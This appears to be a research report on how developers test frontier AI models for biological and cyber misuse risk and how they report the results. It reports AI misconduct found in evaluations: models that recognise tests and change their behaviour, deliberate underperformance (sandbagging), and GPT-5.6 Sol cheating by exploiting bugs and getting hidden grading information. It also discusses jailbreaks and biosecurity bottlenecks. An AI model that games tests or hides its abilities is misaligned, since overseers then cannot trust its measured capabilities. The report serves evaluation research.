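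Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in real biology benchmarks are no longer informative. A set of difficult tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in these tasks, which researchers theorise are relevant to real-world risks. Developers who rely on total scores may therefore be underestimating progress in the area they most want to watch. They could report results on the difficult tasks separately, which would require no extra testing because they already have the models' answers. The link between these tasks and real-world risk is still theoretical, because nobody has observed how a gain on them changes an attacker's chances.

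### Testing for the missing skill

A bottleneck assessment tests one step of the threat model. The argument is that an attack requires a certain skill, that the attackers in question don't have it, and that the model can't give it to them. If all three claims are true, giving everyone access to the model doesn't make the attack possible.

Developers test the last claim with specialist questions, with red-teaming (in which experts try to misuse the model), and sometimes with small trials on human participants. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. It is slower than a benchmark comparison because specialists have to identify the bottleneck, design the test and interpret the answers. The developer also has to draw out the model's full ability, because otherwise a low score is weak evidence that the model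 lacks the capability.

The hardest part is deciding what score is too high. A common choice is the level of a human expert. In the invented example, suppose the models at 68 and 75 take a laboratory troubleshooting test on which experts average 40. The model at 68 scores 25, so the developer concludes that the bottleneck is still in place and stops testing. The model at 75 scores 55. This doesn't prove that a novice could use the model's help in a laboratory, but the developer can no longer rule that out and moves on to a threat simulation.

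Real models have already passed this point on many tests. On one benchmark that companies use, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to the research institute Epoch AI. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). Companies used to cite models' failure to match experts as a reason to think the risk was low. Now that models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, METR considers benchmarks alone insufficient for assessing risk.

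Novices can get much of this benefit when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices who used language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The models did even better when they worked alone, so novices did not get the full benefit of that ability when they had to ask the questions and judge the answers.

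A bottleneck assessment can also fail because the developer chose the wrong bottleneck. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. It disputes the idea, which many people find reassuring, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing it. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, base the argument on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which doesn't settle how often a beginner would succeed. But if they are right, a model could fail a demanding test of laboratory expertise and still be dangerous, because the attacker never needed that expertise.

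The result also depends on what else the attacker can use, including better software that appears after the test. An attacker could combine two models, one good at generating ideas and another good at carrying them out, even though neither would show the dangerous capability if tested alone.

### Whether agents can use biological tools

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), provides early evidence that agents may weaken one bottleneck, the difficulty of using specialised biological software. The study tested seven frontier models, some with open weights.

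The researchers first tested whether the models could pick a suitable tool. Some questions described a function and asked which tool performs it, and many models scored at or near 80% on these. Other questions described a realistic biological design problem, and the model had to work out what kind of tool was needed. All seven models did worse on these. Part of the drop came from refusals and content filters, which often stopped the closed models from answering questions with an element of risk. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse, so refusals and filters don't explain the whole drop.

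Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two tools on simple practice tasks, which required them to navigate each tool's code, recognise what information it needed and run it. The agents often succeeded, but most weren't perfectly consistent, and their reliability varied with the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or from errors in working without supervision. Giving the agents more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert user may struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

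The study doesn't show that agents can design anything dangerous with these tools, and Lee and colleagues call for more targeted tests of that ability. Assessors will then have to decide how much reliability is enough, which depends on the attacker. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of three and each attempt is independent, five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. The agent's inconsistency matters little to an expert who can recognise the successful attempt, but a novice who can't tell a good result from a bad one may gain almost nothing.

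### Simulating the threat

In a threat simulation, the developer measures how often people complete a long stretch of the work with and without the model, so it doesn't have to decide which skill matters most. Simulations of cyber risks don't need human participants, because the model can search an isolated copy of a network for unknown vulnerabilities and try to build a complete attack from them. A developer can repeat such a test many times, whereas biological simulations need people, a laboratory and weeks of work.

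Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public simulation of this kind for biology, a trial held between June and August 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most of them worked at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. There were few earlier hands-on studies, and they were short or limited to about ten people.

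The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

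The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three of the five tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it, a difference far from statistically significant. The trial therefore found no evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices finish the work.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The model group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded, a larger share of the model group succeeded.

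Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, though they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a preplanned one would. The 1.4 also can't be compounded across a sequence of tasks, since the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

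### What a trial of this size can detect

A result of "no significant difference" is reassuring only if the trial would probably have found a difference large enough to matter. The chance of finding such a difference when it exists is the trial's power, and statisticians usually aim for at least 80%.

If the success rate is 6.6% without the model and somewhere above 20% with it, the average rate is about 14.5%. With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much that difference varies by chance, is √(2 × 0.145 × 0.855 / 76), or about 5.7 percentage points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points.

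If the true difference were exactly 11 points, the measured difference would fall short of that line about half the time by chance. For the trial to detect the effect four times out of five, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or just under 5 points, for a total of almost 16 points. The model would have to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%, or from five people finishing to about 17.

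Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and is therefore a little more sensitive. They calculated that the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 17.5%. It had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would bring the rate to about 12%, so it would probably have missed a model that nearly doubled a novice's chance of success.

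The plan was reasonable given what the researchers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and a trial of about 150 people would have had 90% power to detect that gap. Other specialists were also too optimistic about the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success without models and 27% with them.

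The trial was therefore informative about large effects. The forecast gap of 15 percentage points is close to the smallest it could reliably have found, and METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial was much less informative about small effects, which could still matter if many people tried. By the standard two-sided formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, and detecting a 1.4-fold rise, the pooled estimate for a typical task, would take about 1,600 in each.

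No one is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 3,200 beginners. Future trials can get more information from each person by recording how far they progress, as Hong and colleagues did, instead of only counting those who finish. But this assumes that people who get further would eventually complete the work, an assumption that simulations are supposed to avoid.

### Why the novices failed

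Beginners may have failed because they lacked manual skill, in which case better models might not help them much. But if they failed because the models gave bad advice, the problem may disappear as models improve.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' chats and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Before doing the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

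The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding.

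The 41% is an upper estimate of how well the whole group would have done with good advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. Still, the models' mistakes clearly account for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give much better answers to poorly written questions than the mid-2025 models did. They expect that trials with newer models could show a larger effect.

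Hong and colleagues had noticed related problems. Participants found it hard to get accurate answers for this task, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more access alone probably wouldn't have changed much.

Other features of the trial could bias it in either direction. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain. They practised the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project. The trial is therefore a partial simulation, in some ways closer to a series of bottleneck assessments. But a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks on the work and learn to use the models better. The trial also covers only novices. METR expects studies of expert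 teams to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

### Trials take longer than releases

Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, while a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, reports that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench but more than its estimate of $0.4 million for a leading virology benchmark. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than time and experienced staff.

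Medicine has the same problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a language model tested one released 21 months earlier. For preprints, which researchers post before peer review, the median was three months. The more rigorous studies usually describe models that many users have already replaced.

As of early November 2026, no one appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing on 6 November, still treated such trials as future work. The best direct evidence on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory therefore comes from models that are well over a year old. A developer can cite it as a baseline for novices, but not as proof that its newest model is safe.

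METR proposes running trials about every six months, separately from any one release, and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Once participants have been recruited, adding another model costs relatively little. Between trials, developers would rely on faster tests and tighten their safeguards if the next trial found a larger effect. The Frontier Model Forum also favours periodic simulations over one for every model.

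Under this schedule, a dangerous model might be available for some months before a trial reveals the problem. METR considers that tolerable only when misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the developer can reverse the release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse the release, so it would need the results of a trial beforehand.

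## Testing the model at its full ability

A model that fails a dangerous task in a test might still succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, which is the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

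Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes writing better prompts, building scaffolds, training the model further and giving it more computing time. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of this work, even if they haven't done all of it themselves. The estimate matters because someone who steals a model can modify it, and the users of a popular model will try prompts that no evaluator thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test.

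### Four causes of a low score

A low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability being tested. A capable model can also score low because of refusals, a poor set-up or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

| Cause | Example | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real inability | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix the problem on practice tasks, then count any failures that remain |
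| Refusal | The model declines for ethical reasons | Use a version that refuses less, or count the run as a success |
| Poor set-up | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix the bug and run the task again |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model recognises a test and holds back | Compare scores across different tests, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps |

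METR calls refusals and most set-up problems "spurious" failures, because a little extra training or a simple repair removes them. An attacker could do the same, so evaluators should correct these failures even during the final test. They should work on real failures only beforehand, using separate practice tasks, so that they don't tailor the model to the test.

Some failures are harder to classify, such as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of computing budget. Telling it to hurry may help on this task but cause mistakes on another. METR lets evaluators either correct such failures during the test or work on them in practice runs and accept those that remain. In 2024, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

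The pattern of scores can help identify why a model scores poorly. If it fails easy tasks, or its scores on repeated runs of the same task jump between 0 and 9 out of 10, there is probably a problem with the set-up. Jumping scores may also mean that the task is ambiguous. If the total score falls substantially after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as a sign of manipulation, because correcting spurious failures is meant to raise the score.

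Evaluators can check their method for eliciting abilities on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't recover the hidden ability without the password, they have little reason to trust the method on a model whose abilities they don't know.

### What full ability requires

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the release version of a model, or one very close to it. This is difficult because training often continues until shortly before release. Some developers test an earlier snapshot and then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within set limits. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable for now, so a developer that uses them should assume that the final model may be more capable than the tested snapshot.

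The Forum also wants developers to keep a "low-refusal" version for testing only, possibly with extra training in the dangerous skill. Ordinary safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources can recover through jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Testing only the public version therefore mixes up what the model can do with how well its safeguards work. A developer needs to know both, because someone may later defeat the safeguards.

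Tools and computing time also matter. METR's guidelines call for at least a command line, room for the model to reason step by step, and a way to manage tasks too long for its working memory. METR expects developers to have considerably better scaffolds than the basic ones it publishes. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an outside checklist for developers, adds a web browser and other tools suited to the field.

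The effort required depends on the attacker in the threat model. Evaluators can use common tools and known jailbreaks to represent an amateur, but they may have to retrain the model to represent a well-funded group. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to imitate.

This work also takes time that developers may not have. METR's guide to autonomy evaluations estimates that a small, experienced team could follow its elicitation guidelines within a month. A developer that allows only the usual couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment has to reuse methods from earlier models. This is reasonable for a small improvement but riskier for a model with new kinds of ability.

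Comparison with human experts helps readers interpret a model's score, if the comparison is fair. The Forum advises developers to consider whether the humans had outside resources, enough time, a reason to try hard and the right expertise. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its software tasks. They start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR thinks their times probably overstate how long someone familiar with the project would take.

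Developers should also run each task several times, because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, its true chance of success on each could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 39% for six attempts and about 5% for 60. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The number of runs should therefore depend on how often an attacker could try and whether failed attempts would expose them.

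Elicitation techniques keep improving after a model's release, often quickly. The Forum suggests adding a margin to the measured ability, treating the result as valid for a limited time, or both. METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat their score. This second attempt is the most useful of METR's requests because it could prove the evaluators wrong.

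### When the model recognises the test

All these precautions depend on the model trying to succeed. Current models often recognise that they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

In the most informative study, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined six models in a test of whether they respect warnings, and in comparable real cases from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

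The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they know someone is testing them. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models is a small sample and that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. But if they are right, a model can score too low because it misunderstood the test, without intending to hide anything.

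Other evidence suggests that test recognition is becoming more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from Anthropic's examination of its models' internal activity during behavioural tests. An automated judge concluded that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down. Neo Research also found test recognition in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

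*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly by telling models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used one environment and one added sentence. Still, developers could run the same comparison on their own tests at modest scale and publish the difference.

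Most of this evidence concerns how models behave and doesn't show that they hide dangerous skills, but the suspicion that they do is hard to dismiss. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, while scores on some biology tests fell slightly. thezvi worries about sandbagging, but a small fall could also come from chance or changes in training.

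Test recognition therefore weakens low scores as evidence more than high ones. A high score earned without cheating still shows that the model has an ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A low score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if it was not deliberately underperforming. Training the model on similar tasks can sometimes help establish this, because a model that was underperforming may suddenly improve. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply examples of success. Training therefore cannot make a model reveal an attack method that no human has discovered.

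### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results from the same runs. OpenAI had met several of the demands above by giving METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

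METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The model attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. METR then fits a curve relating success to the time each task takes a human. In a simple form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the human time at which the chance of success is one half.

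GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about how METR would check its answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
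|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimate moves so much. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 11 hours, which is the model's horizon. If counting the cheating runs as successes raises the second figure to 65%, the curve is much flatter and crosses 50% at about 150 hours. Adding 20 percentage points on the longest tasks makes the horizon 13 times longer, far beyond the length of any task in the test.

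None of the three scoring methods shows how often the model would have solved the tasks honestly, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. For these reasons, it doesn't consider any of the values a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest value would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the model's rank also depends on the scoring rule.

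Cheating worsened an existing problem, which is that METR has too few tasks that the best models can't solve and therefore considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

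METR still concluded, from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This inference is sensible but weaker than a successful test would have been, because a trend describes what a typical new model can do, and assessors most need to detect models that depart from the trend.

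METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this leave room to measure more capable models, although human judging is slower than automatic scoring. The new tasks do not seem to have solved the problem, judging by the title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

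Later models may cheat less. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Low rates would make METR's scoring choice less important. But METR had warned in June that fewer visible signs of misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because a model might have learned to avoid detection.

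### Whether a test can rule a capability out

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do, and a model that fails a task may succeed after further training or with a better scaffold. A model that lacks one component of a dangerous skill may also learn that component during a task from the information available. Barnett and Thiergart don't think more thorough testing can solve this as long as evaluators infer ability only from behaviour.

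This argument weakens tests for misuse less than tests for loss of control. Human attackers can use only the abilities that people manage to elicit, so a misuse test can be adequate if the evaluators are better at eliciting them than the attackers are. Low-refusal versions of the model and extra training give evaluators an advantage, which disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no evaluator found.

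The Forum's advice on margins and limited early releases implies that a developer doesn't need to prove an upper bound on a model's ability if the measured ability is far below the dangerous level and the developer can respond if the estimate turns out to be wrong. METR has reasoned this way about OpenAI's models. It first judged that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain autonomy risks. It then tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes, and treated the model as a low-risk example of that incremental development.

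It is hard to choose the size of the margin. No developer would have chosen one large enough to cover the rise from 5% to 100% on CyberSecEval 2. That rise partly reflects a weak first attempt, so serious elicitation should leave a smaller gap, but nobody can say how small. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the estimate to which a margin would be added is unclear. With the cheating runs left out, the upper end of METR's interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, and a developer would learn nothing by adding a margin to that number.

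Some developers also rely on a lower buffer threshold, like the one in the UK government's 2023 guide, to warn them before a model reaches a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that the lesser ability and the dangerous one may appear together, or so close together that both appear between two tests and the developer gets no warning. More frequent testing helps only if there is a gap between them.

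A developer can also release a model in stages, first giving it to trusted partners or limiting how much each person can use it, and then watching for abilities that the tests missed. The Forum acknowledges that being able to reverse a release mainly helps with risks that grow gradually and much less with sudden, severe harm. It also warns that autonomous or deceptive abilities could be dangerous before any release.

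The reply is therefore convincing when a closed model scores well below the threshold, its weights are secure, and the attackers of concern are amateurs. It is much weaker when the weights are open, when a state might steal them, or when the model might be deliberately hiding what it can do. In those cases, a developer should treat a low score as inconclusive and prepare as if the model might have the ability, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

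## What the published report must disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's tests only from what the developer tells them. Most of that is in the model report, also called a system card or model card, which developers publish with a new model. Some reports arrive late or not at all. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models, though the promise didn't clearly require them to do so on the day of release.

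A report published on time can still tell readers too little. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read the biological test results for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. The analyst couldn't tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and wasn't sure OpenAI could tell either.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) lists what readers need to know to judge the evaluation results in a model report. Version 1, from August 2025, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Tegan McCaslin, Luca Righetti (GovAI) and six co-authors wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff also contributed.

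The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
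| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers drew out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, who they were and what conditions they worked under, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, the time available for review, and any disagreements |

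Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so a single benchmark usually has to meet only about 19 to 23 of them. For example, a developer that pays people to grade answers has to describe those people, while one that uses another AI model has to describe that model. Neither description is needed for a multiple-choice test.

A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement, and nothing otherwise. For margins of error, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. If 22 criteria apply to a benchmark and the report fully satisfies 8 and meets only the minimum for 6, it earns 11 points, or half the total. STREAM argues that independent scrutiny requires full marks on every criterion.

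The model report itself must contain the information, because readers should have all the evidence in one place. For example, a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing marks only if an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, has seen those details and vouches for them.

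The standard's criteria are also meant to be hard to satisfy with vague language. A developer has to give the question-writers' qualifications and say whether anyone checked the answers independently, rather than just say that it designed the test carefully. Five people used a draft of the standard to score two real reports, and their feedback led to clarifications.

A three-page template helps developers comply. They fill in the first part once, with their threat models, model versions, usual elicitation methods and overall conclusions, and the second part separately for each benchmark. Developers can meet many criteria in a sentence or two, so those that have tested their models properly should have little extra work.

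### The same test reported badly and well

Suppose that an invented company tests an invented model, Heron 3, on a private set of laboratory questions. A poor entry might read:

> We tested Heron 3 on an internal laboratory troubleshooting benchmark. It scored 48%, a modest improvement on Heron 2. This result and our others do not indicate a significant increase in biological risk.

All of this could be true, but readers can't tell whether 48% is high or low. An entry written to meet the criteria is much longer:

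> This test informs our threat model of a small group with no laboratory training that tries to produce a known biological agent. Such groups tend to get stuck when an experiment fails, so we measured how well Heron 3 diagnoses failed experiments. The questions concern ordinary laboratory work and do not test whether a beginner could act on the answers. Two molecular biologists with doctorates wrote 120 questions and the answer key. Two others checked them, and we dropped any question on which they disagreed. Each question offers eight explanations, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the correct ones. In one question of typical difficulty, cells grow for two days and then die. Heron 3 correctly selected exhausted nutrients and a faulty incubator. We tested the released version with all its safeguards on, and an otherwise identical version that we had trained not to refuse. Both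 could search the web and write up to 15,000 words of reasoning per question. We tried six prompts on separate practice questions and used the best one, which we print in the appendix with our other settings. Over five runs, the low-refusal version averaged 57% (95% interval 48% to 66%), with a best run of 61%. The released version averaged 48% (39% to 57%) and refused 18 questions. Fourteen biologists with doctorates, recruited from three universities, averaged 44% (36% to 52%) on the same questions. They had web access but no AI tools, and eight hours to finish, or about four minutes per question. We paid a bonus for high scores. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 30% would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill, because real laboratory work is harder than these questions. Heron 3 scored well above that, so we cannot rule the skill out and are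 releasing the model with our stronger biological safeguards. Had it scored below 30% here and on our two other biology tests, we would have used our standard safeguards. We expect better tools to add 5 to 10 points within six months, and our next model may cross our capability threshold. The safety team had nine working days to consider the results. Two of its seven members wanted a laboratory trial first. The chief executive heard their case and decided against it.

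The first entry suggests a small, harmless gain, while the second describes a model that does at least as well as experts once it stops refusing. The released version was also right on 57% of the 102 questions it answered, so refusals account for the whole gap between the two versions. The first entry also compares Heron 3 only with its predecessor, which can hide risk creep.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

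*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. They chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed at the time, so their results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its evaluations. The reports also came out before STREAM, so no developer could have written one to satisfy it.

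Two researchers independently scored most benchmarks. All three researchers then discussed every judgement and voted on the few disagreements they couldn't settle. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini because time was short. The team also sent each company its results and considered its objections before finishing.

| Report | Date | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
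| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 for any benchmark |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 for any benchmark |

These counts include both partly and fully met criteria, so a benchmark with a count of 11 could receive anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points under STREAM's own scoring.

Developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. Across the three reports, 8 of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one benchmark, and another 8 were at best partly satisfied. A report that combined the best practice on each criterion would earn 12 of 23 points, or 52%.

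The reports had different strengths. Google gave margins of error for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, but left out the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic included the expert scores but left out the margins of error. OpenAI clearly explained how it turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, so readers could at least see which scores it considered concerning.

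Small omissions could change the meaning of a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The version OpenAI used may have been too easy to separate the models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but a sentence on how the format might affect the score would have warned readers.

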